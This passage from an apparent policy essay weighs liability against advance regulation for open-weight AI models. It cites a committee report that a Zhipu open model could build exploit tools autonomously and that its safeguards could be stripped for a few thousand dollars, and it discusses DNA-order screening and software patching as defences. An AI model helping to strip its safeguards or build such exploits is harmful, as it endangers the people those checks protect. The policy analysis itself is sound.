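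The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that making people pay for harm they have caused works badly if they are likely to escape a lawsuit or cannot afford the damages. In those cases, rules that apply before the harm become more attractive. A bank that uses K3 carelessly will usually be easy to find and able to pay, but an anonymous hacker is neither, and nobody could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

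The possible damage from open models is growing. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September 2026 finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws without human help. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model whose maker had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that someone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

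Rules on use can apply before anyone suffers harm, as England's offence of possessing a tool for fraud does. They can also cover other things an attacker needs. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and a government could require all its domestic suppliers to do so, whichever model the customer had consulted. A hacker needs much less from outside suppliers, so the main remaining measure against one with a private copy of a strong model is to fix software flaws before they are exploited, which an open model can also help defenders do.
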